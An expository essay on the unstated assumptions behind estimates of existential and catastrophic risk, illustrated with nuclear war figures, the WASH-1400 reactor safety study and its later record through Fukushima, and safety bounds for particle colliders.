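# Hidden assumptions in estimates of existential and catastrophic risk

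## What an estimate of existential risk assumes

An existential catastrophe is an event that causes human extinction or a permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. A global catastrophe is a disaster that does severe harm worldwide, though authors differ on how severe the harm must be. *Climate Endgame* (2022), a paper by Luke Kemp and colleagues on extreme warming, uses losses of 10% and 25% of the world's population as markers and acknowledges that both are partly arbitrary. Researchers assign probabilities to such events to compare dangers, to argue for spending on prevention, and sometimes only to draw attention to a neglected subject.

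Two estimates of existential risk can differ more than a thousandfold without conflicting, because they may cover different hazards. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the coming century at about one in six. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues used the survival record of the genus *Homo* to put the chance of extinction from natural causes below 1 in 870,000 a year, or roughly 1 in 8,700 a century. *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins, 2025) reports both figures. Most of Ord's total comes from technologies that people have built or may yet build, while the survival record concerns hazards such as asteroids. A reader given only the two numbers would not know why they differ.

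Humanity has never gone extinct, so analysts can't calculate the probability of extinction from its past frequency, as an insurer can for house fires. *Probabilities, methodologies and the evidence base in existential risk assessments* (Rowe and Beard, 2018) makes this point and adds that analysts must use judgement to decide how other events, such as supervolcanic eruptions or nuclear near misses, bear on the probability of extinction. Relying only on the frequency of past extinctions would give a probability of zero, and the same method would have given zero in 1944 for a nuclear attack on a city. Anyone who estimates the risk must therefore draw conclusions about an unobserved event from observed ones. Doing so requires assumptions, which are claims that the estimate needs in order to hold and that the analysis does not itself establish.

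### An invented estimate, taken apart

Suppose an analyst estimates a 0.5% chance that nuclear war will end civilisation in the next hundred years. She counts four crises in the past eighty years that could have led to nuclear war, or 0.05 a year. She guesses that one such crisis in fifty turns into full-scale war, so the yearly chance of war is 0.05 × 1/50 = 0.001. The chance of at least one war in a century is then 1 − 0.999^100, or about 9.5%. She also guesses that one full-scale war in twenty would end civilisation, which gives just under 0.5%. Real estimates take this form too. *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood of Existential Hazards* (Beard, Rowe and Fox, 2020) describes one by Martin Hellman, who multiplied the probabilities of four successive events on the way to nuclear war.

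Her statement fixes an event, a period and a policy background, which together make up the assumptions of scope. The event is the end of civilisation, so a war that kills a billion people but leaves working states behind does not count. She never mentions the policy background, which is a world whose arsenals, treaties and emergency hotlines stay roughly as they are. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of ways in which AI could cause extinction, argues that a single probability is informative when its time horizon, evidence, endpoint and assumptions about circumstances are clear, since two estimates may differ only because they concern different circumstances. *The existential risk space of climate change* calls for more detail, including the mechanism of the threat and the systems it would affect.

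An estimate of existential risk depends on how much people will do to reduce that risk, but this assumption is easy to leave out. When Beard and colleagues compared dozens of estimates, they generally interpreted each one on the assumption that people would keep mitigating the risk about as much as they did when the estimate was made. They suspect that this overstates future danger because it ignores new technology and better governance, though they add that economic development can also make global systems more fragile. Publishing an estimate may even change how much people do to reduce the risk, if it alarms a government into acting.

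The analyst also makes structural assumptions, namely that crises arrive at a steady average rate, that each is independent of the last, and that war can begin only out of a crisis. The calculation therefore gives zero probability to a war started by a false alarm on a quiet day. It is also risky to infer a steady rate from a short record. Rowe and Beard retell an example from the risk analyst Gordon Woo, in which six earthquakes struck Parkfield, California, between 1857 and 1966, about 22 years apart. On that pattern the next was due in 1988, but it came in 2004.

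The structure contains parameters, which here are the one in fifty and the one in twenty. If one crisis in ten, rather than one in fifty, leads to war and everything else stays the same, the final figure rises from 0.5% to about 2%.

The count of four crises depends on an assumption about which episodes belong in the record. An analyst who counts only the Cuban Missile Crisis gets 0.12%, while one who counts twelve dangerous episodes gets 1.3%. Real analysts face the same choice. *When Communication Enables Catastrophe*, a recent study of nuclear risk, justifies its starting probabilities by citing three incidents: the Cuban crisis of 1962, the Soviet false alarm of 1983 that Stanislav Petrov declined to treat as an attack, and the NATO exercise Able Archer later that year. Rowe and Beard see no clear way to decide which episodes to count. Leaving out near misses understates the risk, but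 including them requires deciding how close to disaster an episode must have come, which is a matter of opinion.

Deciding what counts as an "ending" requires assumptions about value. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, the philosopher Hilary Greaves (2023) argues that human extinction alone is a poor definition, because humanity will die out some day whatever anyone does, and because evolution into a successor species need not be a disaster. Her revised definition is the premature extinction of intelligent, sentient life that originated on Earth. This still excludes a permanent worldwide dictatorship, or a nuclear war after which a small population lives at subsistence level for good. To include such cases, she considers definitions based on lost value or lost potential, with premature extinction as the benchmark for how bad an outcome is. The benchmark works only if premature extinction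 is enormously bad. People who judge the future by the total welfare of everyone who will ever live readily accept that it is, but those who give reducing suffering a very strong priority over happiness may not.

In *Democratising Risk*, Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp object that defining existential risk by lost value ties the field to one group's values. They would study the risks separately from the ethics of extinction. This makes the forecasting question clearer, but someone still has to choose a threshold, as the 10% and 25% markers in *Climate Endgame* show. Calling a loss "permanent" also involves a forecast. As Greaves notes, someone writing shortly after a dictatorship had taken over the world could not be certain that it would last.

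Suppose the analyst writes that her figure of one in twenty is a guess. That assumption is weak and needs better evidence to strengthen it, but readers can see it, dispute it and put in another number. Her assumption that the arsenals will not change is hidden because the published analysis does not state it, and it would be hidden even if excellent evidence supported it. Somebody has to notice it before anyone can dispute it.

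An estimate's assumptions can also be lost after publication. Rowe and Beard observe that people produce probabilities for purposes other than prediction. Hellman openly understated his figure for nuclear war because he believed more people would then take it seriously. The economist Nicholas Stern needed a probability of extinction to set a discount rate, the rate at which economists mark down future benefits. On Rowe and Beard's account, he chose the number that gave the highest pure discount rate he thought justifiable. If either number is copied into a table of risk estimates without its purpose, it looks like a forecast. Stern also seems to have relied on earlier statements by the astronomer Martin Rees. If he did, their estimates are not fully independent, even if a table lists them separately.

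### Frequency, belief and two sorts of doubt

Statisticians use "probability" in two senses. On the frequency view, an event's probability is the share of repeated trials in which it would occur over the long run. On the degree-of-belief view, usually called Bayesian, it is how strongly a person expects the event, given what they know. Most researchers on existential risk use degrees of belief because an unrepeatable event has no long run. Public health specialists, however, often still prefer frequencies.

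Degrees of belief are not free of rules. Bayes' theorem fixes how evidence E should change the probability of a hypothesis H:

P(H|E) = P(E|H) × P(H) / P(E)

P(H) is the prior, the probability of H before the evidence, and P(H|E) is the conditional probability of H given E. People who start from different priors end up close together when evidence is plentiful, but not when it is sparse. Beard and colleagues imagine an asteroid of a certain size that strikes Earth with a true probability of 0.004 a year, and a record of 100 years. The chance that the record contains no strike is 0.996^100, or about 67%. Someone who initially thinks that rates of 0.004 and 0.0004 are equally likely would, after a century without a strike, lower the probability of the higher rate only from 50% to 41%. Someone who began at 90% would end at 86%, so the gap between the two would grow slightly, from 40 to 45 percentage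 points.

To remedy this, Woo uses near misses as evidence, such as asteroids that passed close to Earth without hitting it. This effectively lengthens the record, but it requires the judgement already described about what counts as near.

Parameter uncertainty is doubt about the value of a number in a model, such as the one in fifty, and analysts can express it as a range. Rowe and Beard cite an estimate by Anthony Barrett and colleagues that puts the yearly probability of accidental nuclear war between the United States and Russia at 0.001% to 7%, with 90% confidence. Rowe and Beard conclude that the matter should not wait, which seems right because an upper end of 7% a year is itself a reason for concern. Policymakers may instead take so wide a range as a sign that nobody knows anything and the matter can wait.

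Model uncertainty is doubt about whether the model has the right structure, and ranges for the inputs do not capture it. If a model omits one route to war, the true value may lie outside even a range that spans nearly four orders of magnitude (factors of ten). Beard and colleagues warn that multiplying ranges together overstates the uncertainty, since several extreme values seldom coincide. They also warn that simple models of past frequencies can understate it when the conditions behind the data have changed.

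### The past that survivors can see

The historical record also cannot show how likely an accident is if that accident would have prevented anyone from existing to record it, however carefully the events are counted. Suppose intelligent life could arise on a thousand planets, and a kind of accident sterilises nine hundred of them before anyone appears to keep records. Historians on the remaining hundred would all find no such accident in their past. If it had sterilised only one planet, historians on the other 999 would find the same. In terms of Bayes' theorem, given that observers exist, the probability of a record without the accident is 1 on either hypothesis, so the record provides no evidence about whether such accidents are common or rare.

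The historical record cannot include catastrophes that would have prevented our existence. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) call the gap left by this observation selection effect an anthropic shadow. Floods and ordinary epidemics are not hidden in this way, because they leave survivors who can count them. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom allowed for the effect when they estimated the danger from particle physics experiments, but according to Beard and colleagues most authors ignore it. David Manheim, writing about natural pandemics, gives it as one reason why past patterns are an uncertain guide to present risk.

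A bound drawn from humanity's long survival, like the 1 in 870,000 a year, therefore needs an argument that the shadow is small. The survival record is also good evidence only that natural hazards seldom wipe out foragers, so applying it to a world of cities that depend on electric grids requires a further assumption. As ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins report, the risk analyst Seth Baum cautions that the bound ignores how the hazards early humans survived would interact with the fragile systems of modern civilisation.

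### How researchers arrive at the published figures

Complaints about method predate most current estimates. Tonn and Stiefel (2013) wrote in *Evaluating methods for estimating existential risks* that researchers and commissions had called the risk of human extinction high without using a rigorous method suited to estimating it. They assessed seven methods against nine criteria, including the effort required, the transparency of inputs and outputs, credibility with policymakers and accuracy in other fields.

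In the simplest method Tonn and Stiefel considered, a person gives a number after some reflection. Other methods make more of the reasoning explicit. In the "whole evidence Bayesian" approach, the assessor divides the danger into mutually exclusive threats and judges each. In evidential reasoning, the assessor says how far each piece of evidence supports survival and how far it supports extinction, and the two need not add up to one. For example, evidence about human adaptability might give 30% support to surviving the next thousand years and 10% to extinction, leaving 60% committed to neither. A single probability cannot represent that remainder. Tonn and Stiefel also considered Bayesian networks, scans of the factors that influence extinction, extinction scenarios used as anchors for judgement, and computer-intensive modelling of possible worlds. They concluded that researchers should combine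 the methods.

Beard and colleagues then surveyed existing research, collecting 67 quantified claims about 13 kinds of hazard. They rated ten methods, some in use and others available but not in use, on four criteria. Rigour was how well a method uses limited evidence, and uncertainty was how well it expresses doubt and corrects bias. Accessibility was whether a small research group could apply it, and utility was whether its results would help with policy and communication. The ratings ran from Very Low to High, with an asterisk on those in which the team had less confidence.

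| Method | What the analyst does | Rigour | Uncertainty | Accessibility | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analytical argument | Reasons from general premises, such as humanity's place in its own history | Very Low | Very Low | High | Very Low |
| Extrapolation and toy models | Projects past frequencies or multiplies a few steps | Low | Low | High | Low |
| Fault trees | Works back from a failure through "and" and "or" conditions | Medium | Low | Medium* | Medium* |
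| Bayesian networks | Links events by conditional probabilities | High/Medium | High | Low | Medium* |
| Adapted large models | Extends an existing model, for instance of climate | High | High | Very Low | High |
| Individual opinion | States a personal judgement | Low/Medium | Very Low | High | Low |
| Opinion surveys | Averages many judgements | Medium | Low | Medium* | Low |
| Weighted aggregation | Gives some judges more weight, often for past accuracy | Low/Medium | Low | Low | Low |
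| Enhanced solicitation | Trains or questions experts, or has them revise after seeing others' reasons | High/Medium | Medium* | Low | Medium* |
| Prediction markets | Reads a probability off the price of a bet | Medium | Low | Medium* | Low |

Beard and colleagues acknowledge that the ratings are informal judgements, and they decline to name a best method. The details behind the ratings are more informative. The best-known analytical approach, the "doomsday argument", treats a person alive today as a random draw from all the humans who will ever live, which makes it unlikely that this person is among the very earliest. One version gives less than a 2.5% chance that humanity dies out within 5,100 years, while another gives a 20% chance that it dies out within the next century. The versions differ in whether they count years or people and in how they spread the danger over time. Researchers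 using the argument could run the calculation under several such assumptions and report how much the results vary, but Beard and colleagues found that they seldom do.

Two sides in a dispute over laboratory-made influenza used the same toy model and, by Beard and colleagues' account, reached estimates more than seven orders of magnitude apart, even though toy models look more objective because they start from data. When the record contains no large events, modellers assume a mathematical curve that links small events to large ones. They have used a power law for deaths from biological attacks and an exponential curve for deaths from influenza. The choice matters because, under a power law, probability falls much more slowly as events get larger, and choosing the right curve would require observations of the large events missing from the record.

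Opinion is more common than either. Of the 66 sources in the review, 45% relied at least partly on the subjective opinion of the author or others, without direct reference to a specific model, data or analytical argument. These included every source on AI. Beard and colleagues object to how authors present expert opinion, not to its use, which has a good record in other sciences. A few hours of training can teach most people to judge their own uncertainty reliably, but few authors reported such training or quantified their uncertainty. Many instead gave a precise figure and described it in vague language.

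Beard and colleagues think that careful authors leave out their uncertainty and reasoning, which take little work to include, mainly to protect their reputations. In their view, expressing uncertainty makes an author look less credible, and setting out the reasoning gives critics something to find wrong. They cite no study of authors' motives, so this is an informed guess, but one episode in their review lends it some support. Manheim asked specialists in infectious disease about a natural disease that kills a billion people. Many at first disputed that it could happen. When he pressed them to name a fundamental reason why it could not, and to describe the properties such a disease would need, they gave useful answers and agreed fairly well with one another. They still refused to let him quote them because they feared that discussing the subject would damage their reputations.

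If the explanation is right, the estimates people repeat most confidently may be those whose authors disclosed least. Beard and colleagues want full statements of method and uncertainty, at least in work meant for other researchers. Their model is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which uses separate vocabularies for how likely a finding is and how confident its authors are in it. They disagree with Tonn and Stiefel on one recommendation, to show a panel of experts the results of all methods before asking for an overall judgement. They fear this would blend different perspectives into one and lose what each had to offer.

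### Probability and severity

Beard, Rowe and Fox set out to study only how researchers estimate the probability of a threat, and left its severity aside. Baum, who works at the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI), replied in 2020 that the two do not separate so easily. In his summary for GCRI he reasons from the definition. An existential catastrophe is an event whose severity passes some minimum, whether the minimum is the collapse of civilisation or extinction, and so its probability already contains a judgement about severity:

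P(existential catastrophe) = P(initial event) × P(severity reaches the threshold | initial event)

The invented estimate multiplies a 9.5% chance of full-scale war by a one in twenty chance that such a war would end civilisation, which gives about 0.5%. Another analyst might accept the same chance of war but lower the threshold from the end of civilisation to the fall of most national governments. If that analyst thinks one full-scale war in four would bring this about, the estimate becomes 2.4%. The two factors also call for different expertise, since the first concerns crises and commanders and the second concerns harvests, trade and what survivors do.

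Beard, Rowe and Fox recognized part of this problem. They say that probability alone is enough if severity is held constant at extinction, and that many of the estimates they collected concern lesser or vaguely defined harms. Baum goes further, because even with the threshold fixed at extinction, the analyst must still estimate how often an event reaches it. The probability of reaching a threshold also doesn't fully capture severity. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* expresses expected loss as the probability of an event multiplied by the average loss if it happens, and two events with the same probability of passing a threshold can differ greatly in that average.

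Baum also noticed from the ratings that easy-to-use methods tend to produce poor results. Better numbers therefore take more effort, and he doubts that the effort is always worthwhile. An action that reduces a risk and has no downside is good whatever the size of the risk, and decision-makers often learn more from the analysis than from the final figure.

Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *Existential Risk Assessment*, welcomed the reply and accepted that there is a trade-off between rigour and accessibility. They maintained that researchers could easily improve on both, which fits their earlier complaint that authors skip steps that take almost no effort. They added that a term like "existential catastrophe" can either describe an event or pass judgement on it, so setting Baum's threshold may itself be a moral decision. They also stressed that the kind of claim that is appropriate depends on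 the context. A rough figure for extinction may be good enough for choosing a discount rate, as Stern's was meant to be, but of little use to someone deciding how much to spend on preventing a particular disaster.

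## Reactor accidents and the assumption of independent failures

In the summer of 1972, the US Atomic Energy Commission asked a team led by Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to estimate how often American power reactors would melt down and how much harm the meltdowns would cause. No commercial reactor of the kind they studied had ever melted down. The worst accident they reported would kill about 3,300 people in the short term, a catastrophe but far from an existential one. Reactor cores have melted since then, so this is a rare case in which readers can now check the estimate against events.

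An earlier estimate had come from a poll of experts. The American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* describes a 1957 report to Congress on a hypothetical accident that could kill 3,400 people. The experts put its probability at around one in a million per reactor-year (one reactor running for one year), and the Atomic Energy Commission conceded that nobody would ever know the exact value. Rasmussen had sixty people, three years and about four million dollars to produce a better estimate. In October 1975 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which had taken over the regulation of reactors that January, published the results as the *Reactor Safety Study*, usually known by its document number, WASH-1400.

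### How the trees work

A reactor needs cooling even after it shuts down, because radioactive fragments in the fuel go on giving off heat. An event tree begins with something going wrong and follows the consequences forward. Say a large pipe bursts and the cooling water escapes as steam. If the emergency cooling system starts, the core survives. If it doesn't, the fuel melts, and the tree branches again on whether the containment building holds. The analyst finds the probability of each path by multiplying along its branches:

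P(pipe bursts and core melts) = P(pipe bursts) × P(emergency cooling fails | pipe bursts)

Emergency cooling systems have failed too rarely for analysts to estimate the last term from past failures, so they have to use a fault tree. They start from the system's failure and work backwards through its possible causes until they reach parts, such as pumps and valves, for which engineers have failure records.

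Suppose, with invented numbers, that the system has two pumps and needs only one. A pump fails if its motor fails (9 times in 10,000) or its power supply fails (once in 10,000), so the analyst adds these probabilities and gets 1 in 1,000. Cooling fails only if both pumps fail, so the analyst multiplies the two pumps' probabilities and gets one in a million. If a pipe bursts once in 1,000 reactor-years, a core melts this way once in a billion reactor-years.

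Rasmussen's team screened thousands of paths and combined the probabilities of those that ended in a melted core. The total was about one in 20,000 per reactor-year, or one chance in 200 each year for the hundred reactors expected by 1980. They thought the typical melt would kill nobody and only about one in 5,000 would kill a thousand people or more. For a hundred reactors, that was one chance in a million each year. They noted in the executive summary that a meteor was equally likely to strike an American population centre and kill a thousand people.

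The meteor comparison counts only people who die soon after the accident. The same summary includes an accident that would cause about 170 extra cancers a year and has a one-in-a-million chance per reactor-year. Most of the cancers would appear over a few decades, so the total would run to several thousand. For a hundred reactors, the chance of that accident is one in 10,000 a year, a hundred times the chance of the meteor strike. The team left out delayed illness because they had no matching figures for other kinds of accident. That is a fair reason for a technical table, but the omission makes the meteor comparison a poor guide to the whole risk.

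### Two pumps on one cable

When the analyst multiplies the two pumps' failure rates, she assumes that the failure of one makes the failure of the other no more likely. Now suppose both pumps draw their power from the same cable. Each still fails once in 1,000 times, but a tenth of those failures now stop both pumps at once:

P(both fail) = 0.0001 + (0.0009 × 0.0009) ≈ 0.0001

The pumps fail together about once in 10,000 times instead of once in a million, so the path to a melted core becomes a hundred times more likely. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, and it limits how much backup equipment can help. Adding a third pump would cut the chance of total failure to one in a billion if all three were independent, but would leave it at about one in 10,000 if they shared the cable.

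### The Lewis review

After critics attacked the study, particularly its executive summary, the NRC appointed a review group in July 1977 under the physicist Harold Lewis. Its seven members included both earlier critics and defenders of the study. In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) approved of the trees as a method but were much less happy with the numbers that Rasmussen's team had put into them.

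The team had not forgotten about common causes. Their way of handling them appears in the calculation for three neighbouring control rods, which must slide into the core to shut the reactor down. One rod fails about once in 10,000 times. If the rods fail independently, all three fail together once in a trillion times. As an upper bound, the team supposed that in 1% of cases where one rod fails they all do, which gives one in a million. They then multiplied the two bounds and took the square root:

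√(10⁻¹² × 10⁻⁶) = 10⁻⁹

The study estimated the probability at one in a billion by taking the midpoint, on a logarithmic scale, between a lower bound of about one in a trillion and an upper bound of about one in a million. Lewis and colleagues wrote that the arbitrariness of this "boggles the mind". They considered the lower bound absurd and saw no reason why the truth should lie midway between the bounds on a logarithmic scale. An ordinary average of the same bounds is about one in two million, 500 times higher than the study's estimate.

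Operating experience suggested a smaller error in the study's estimate for the shutdown system as a whole. NRC staff knew of one case in 659 reactor-years, when a test at a German plant found the system inoperable. From this they calculated a failure probability of roughly 6 in 100,000 each time a reactor needed to shut down, four or five times the study's estimate. This evidence is limited to a single case, though it comes from an actual reactor.

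Some of the study's other assumptions hardly mattered. The team fitted nearly all their data to one type of curve, the log-normal, including data that looked nothing like it, but the reviewers thought this had changed the results by a factor of two or three at most. They worried more about paths to an accident that the team had discarded as too unlikely to matter. A fire or an earthquake could set off one of those paths by disabling several systems together. Common causes also give less warning, because a common cause may produce all the failures needed for an accident the first time it occurs. If an accident instead takes three independent failures, each with one chance in a hundred, the first two should occur together about a hundred times for every accident, and engineers can learn from those occasions.

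On 22 March 1975, seven months before the final report appeared, a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama knocked out several safety systems that should have been independent. The plant had violated rules on keeping cables apart so that a fire in one cable tray could not disable both a system and its backup. After five and a half hours, the operators had lost control of all eleven relief valves. Their only source of water was a pump that was meant for another job and too small to suffice for long, but they repaired the valves in time.

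Rasmussen's team later put the chance that such a fire would melt the core at 1 in 300. They reached this estimate by treating the time at which the last four valves failed as random. But those valves failed because they had run out of compressed air, which came from a shared tank. Lewis and colleagues observed that, by the same reasoning, a car that has just gone 250 miles on a full tank has a 15% chance of going 500 miles on the next tank.

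The reviewers could not tell whether the study's estimate of one in 20,000 was too high or too low. Weak treatment of common causes lowered it, while cautious regulatory assumptions and leaving out people's ability to improvise raised it. The reviewers were sure only that the study's margin of error, a factor of five either way, was too small, and they declined to offer a replacement. One reviewer, Frank von Hippel, doubted that anyone could apply the method to a reactor well enough to show that core melts were much rarer than experience had so far established. In *Nuclear Reactors*, a television episode of The MacNeil/Lehrer Report, Lewis said he thought Rasmussen agreed that the study had understated its uncertainty.

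Others defended the central estimate. Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review of the Reactor Safety Study* concluded that the study's average was most likely 12 times too high and could not be too low by a factor of four or more. It also found the error bars too narrow by a factor of 13, and so agreed with the Lewis committee that the study had understated its uncertainty. The company had itself helped to analyse data for WASH-1400. *WASH-1400: A Comparison of Experience and Prediction* (1981) reports a milder industry view, that the study had perhaps understated its error bounds but not necessarily "greatly".

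The NRC sided with the reviewers. In a policy statement that its chairman, Joseph Hendrie (1979), sent to Congress on 18 January, it withdrew its endorsement of the executive summary and said it no longer regarded the overall risk estimate as reliable. It did not withdraw the study itself, and staff could still use the trees to compare one design or accident sequence with another, where an error common to both would partly cancel. The Commission wanted staff to use such methods more widely, but told them to send out copies of WASH-1400 only with the Lewis report attached. According to a history that the NRC now hosts, the team presented its low probabilities with an assurance that "belied its underlying uncertainty".

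### Three Mile Island

Ten weeks after the policy statement, on 28 March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania lost the flow of water to its steam generators. A relief valve opened to let off pressure and stuck open. The indicator in the control room showed only that the valve had received the signal to close, so the operators believed it had closed. Cooling water escaped through the valve for more than two hours. A gauge also led the operators to think the system held too much water, so they cut back the emergency cooling, which had started automatically and was working. About half the core melted. The containment building held, and little radioactivity escaped. Rasmussen's team had also expected most core melts to release little radioactivity, but for a different reason. They thought the molten fuel would eventually eat through the building's concrete floor and the soil below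 would trap most of the radioactivity.

The Three Mile Island accident partly supported WASH-1400, which had identified small losses of coolant, unplanned shutdowns and human error as important sources of risk. Lewis and colleagues had complained that the NRC's research and regulation did not reflect this. The operators at Three Mile Island also made the accident worse, and Lewis and colleagues had thought WASH-1400 might have missed sequences in which operators made things much worse. But they had also suspected that it gave operators too little credit for rescuing a reactor in trouble, as operators had at Browns Ferry, and they could see no way of balancing the two errors.

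The operators' actions at Three Mile Island are hard to represent in a fault tree. An analyst can assign an operator a failure rate, as she would a valve, and multiply it by the others, but this treats the failures as independent. At Three Mile Island, the operators made several decisions in a row based on one mistaken belief about the water level, and they throttled equipment that had not failed. That belief was a common cause of their errors, and another backup pump would not have helped while they were convinced that the reactor had too much water. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, later argued that risk assessments still assumed far fewer mistakes by plant workers than operating experience showed.

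### The record through Fukushima

A reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded in 1986. In March 2011 an earthquake cut off outside power to the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, a tsunami flooded its emergency generators, and three reactors melted down. By then the world's commercial reactors had run for roughly 14,500 reactor-years. At a rate of one meltdown per 20,000 reactor-years, the expected number of meltdowns was 0.7. The actual number was three if Fukushima counts as one accident, or five if each of its melted reactors counts separately.

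Whether to count melted reactors or accidents depends on whether the meltdowns were independent. If all five were, the chance of seeing at least that many at the rate WASH-1400 predicted would be about 1 in 1,100. But one tsunami disabled all three reactors at Fukushima. If those three count as one accident, the total is three accidents, and the chance of at least that many is about 1 in 27. Treating the Fukushima reactors as independent makes the evidence against WASH-1400 look about forty times stronger than it is. An analyst makes the same mistake by multiplying the failure probabilities of two pumps that share a cable.

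Even on the lower count of melts, the worldwide record fits poorly with the study's central figure of one in 20,000, but it fits the upper end of the stated range quite well. At that upper end, one in 4,000, or five times the central figure, the expected number of melts is 3.6, so a count of three or five would not be surprising. The record fits even less well with the suggestion that the central figure was 12 times too high, which implies 0.06 melts over the same period. The record of melts does not test the meteor comparison, which concerned accidents that promptly kill a thousand people.

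### Whether old and new reactors belong in one record

These calculations treat every reactor that ever ran as the same kind of trial, which many engineers consider unfair. The *Reactor Safety Study* covered water-cooled American designs, whereas Chernobyl's reactor used graphite to sustain the chain reaction and had no American-style containment building. American commercial reactors had one core melt in somewhat under 4,000 reactor-years of operation by 2011. The study's rate implies about 0.2 melts over that many reactor-years, with a little under a one in five chance of at least one, so the American record is only weak evidence against the rate. Rasmussen's team had also warned readers not to multiply their figure by the thousand reactors that might exist in 2000, because cars and aircraft had become safer with experience and newer plants already looked better than the ones they had analysed.

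Supporters of pooling can reply that WASH-1400 pooled reactors too, since it examined two plants in detail and applied the results to a hundred. Lewis and colleagues objected that many of the others lacked an automatic pump trip, which in one of the two plants cut the calculated chance of a meltdown after a failed shutdown by a factor of ten. Anyone who accepts two plants as stand-ins for a hundred has a weak case for refusing to count the accidents at the rest. In 1989 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission published a draft successor to WASH-1400 that covered five plants.

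Leaving accidents out creates another problem. Engineers fix what went wrong after each one, so the same accident can almost never happen again in quite the same way. If that is enough to exclude an accident, the record will always be nearly empty, no matter how many accidents happen. Fukushima is especially hard to exclude on grounds of design, because its reactors were boiling-water models of American origin, and one of the two plants in WASH-1400 was a boiling-water reactor. Its location is a better argument, because most plants don't face a tsunami. But then the analyst has to show that floods, fires and earthquakes elsewhere couldn't have the same effect, and the Lewis group found WASH-1400 unconvincing on these common causes.

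Pooling everything, however, ignores improvements that did work. Analysts can instead keep the old accidents but give them less weight as designs and training change. They must then choose the weights, and with so few accidents, their choice can determine the estimate.

More years of operation will only slowly help settle the rate of core melts. Between 2011 and 2024 the world's reactors added about 5,000 reactor-years without another melt. If melts are independent, the chance of such a period is about 18% at the pooled rate of five reactors in 14,500 reactor-years, and 78% at WASH-1400's rate. The record since 2011 therefore favours WASH-1400's lower rate by a factor of about four, which is too little to persuade anyone who began with a firm view of which reactors to count.

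## Particle colliders and the chance that a safety argument is wrong

Engineers can check an estimate of reactor accidents against later accidents, though the record grows slowly. An accident that destroyed the Earth would leave nobody to check, so physicists who want to run a powerful new particle collider have to show beforehand that it is safe. A collider accelerates beams of particles to almost the speed of light and smashes them together, which concentrates energy in a tiny volume. Two colliders have raised fears of such an accident. Brookhaven National Laboratory, in New York State, planned to start colliding gold nuclei in its Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) in 1999. CERN, near Geneva, was preparing to start the more powerful Large Hadron Collider (LHC) in 2008.

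### Vacuum decay, strangelets and black holes

Physicists think empty space can exist in more than one state, much as water can be liquid or solid. If space is not already in its lowest-energy state, a violent enough collision might shift a small region into a lower one. This change, called vacuum decay, would then spread at the speed of light and destroy everything it reached.

Strangelets are hypothetical lumps of matter that contain strange quarks as well as the up and down quarks of ordinary nuclei. A negatively charged strangelet would attract positively charged nuclei, absorb them and grow, perhaps until it turned the whole planet into a ball about 100 metres in radius. A positively charged strangelet would repel nuclei and sit harmlessly in whatever solid it landed in. *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, Brookhaven's safety review by Jaffe, Busza and colleagues, lists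 four conditions for a disaster. Strange matter must be stable in bulk, small lumps of it must last long enough to do damage, its stable form must carry a negative charge, and the collisions must be able to make such a lump. The reviewers thought each condition unlikely.

Fears about the LHC centred on black holes. In some theories, space has extra dimensions and gravity becomes strong over very short distances, so the LHC could make microscopic black holes. Physicists expect these to vanish almost instantly by giving off Hawking radiation, which Stephen Hawking derived from quantum theory. If one did not vanish, it might settle inside the Earth and consume it.

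The usual reply to all these fears is that such collisions already happen in nature. Cosmic rays, which are fast nuclei from space, have been striking planets, stars and one another for billions of years. In 1983 Piet Hut and Martin Rees counted the collisions that could have set off a vacuum decay in time to reach the Earth by now. Jaffe and colleagues updated the figures and estimated about 10⁴⁷ such collisions between iron nuclei at RHIC's energies. RHIC would add 2 × 10¹¹ collisions over ten years. Dividing RHIC's total by the natural one gives an upper limit of 2 × 10⁻³⁶ on the chance that RHIC triggers a decay. For nuclei as heavy as gold, which are rarer in cosmic rays, the limit is 2 × 10⁻²⁶.

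Strangelets are harder to rule out in this way because their speed affects whether they survive. A cosmic ray that hits the Moon would throw any strangelet forward at nearly the speed of light, and it would probably break up before it came to rest. RHIC's two beams meet head-on, so a strangelet could emerge almost at rest and survive. Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999), in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, therefore considered head-on collisions between cosmic rays in space.

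Let p be the chance that one such collision makes a dangerous strangelet. Slow strangelets would drift into the gas that forms stars, and Dar and colleagues calculated that an average star would contain 10¹⁶ × p of them after ten billion years. Each would eventually destroy its star in something like a supernova. A typical galaxy has about 25 billion stars, so it would lose

(2.5 × 10¹⁰ stars × 10¹⁶ p) / 10¹⁰ years = 2.5 × 10¹⁶ p stars a year.

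Astronomers see about five supernovae per galaxy every thousand years. Dar and colleagues reasoned that astronomers could not have overlooked a new kind of explosion half as common, or 0.0025 per galaxy per year, so p must be below 10⁻¹⁹. RHIC would produce 2 × 10¹⁰ collisions a year, so the chance of a dangerous strangelet is below 2 × 10⁻⁹ per year.

### Bounds and estimates

This figure is an upper bound on the risk. The supernova calculation would give the same result even if dangerous strangelets could not exist and the true risk were zero. Dar and colleagues' treatment of the LHC shows that a bound can also change greatly without any new reason to think the collisions dangerous. The LHC's lead beams would be 30 times more energetic than RHIC's, and cosmic rays of that energy are much scarcer, which leaves fewer natural collisions for comparison. The bound therefore weakens by a factor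 of about 53,000, to roughly one in 10,000 a year. If collisions between iron nuclei produce strangelets as readily as collisions between lead nuclei, the bound tightens again by about eleven orders of magnitude.

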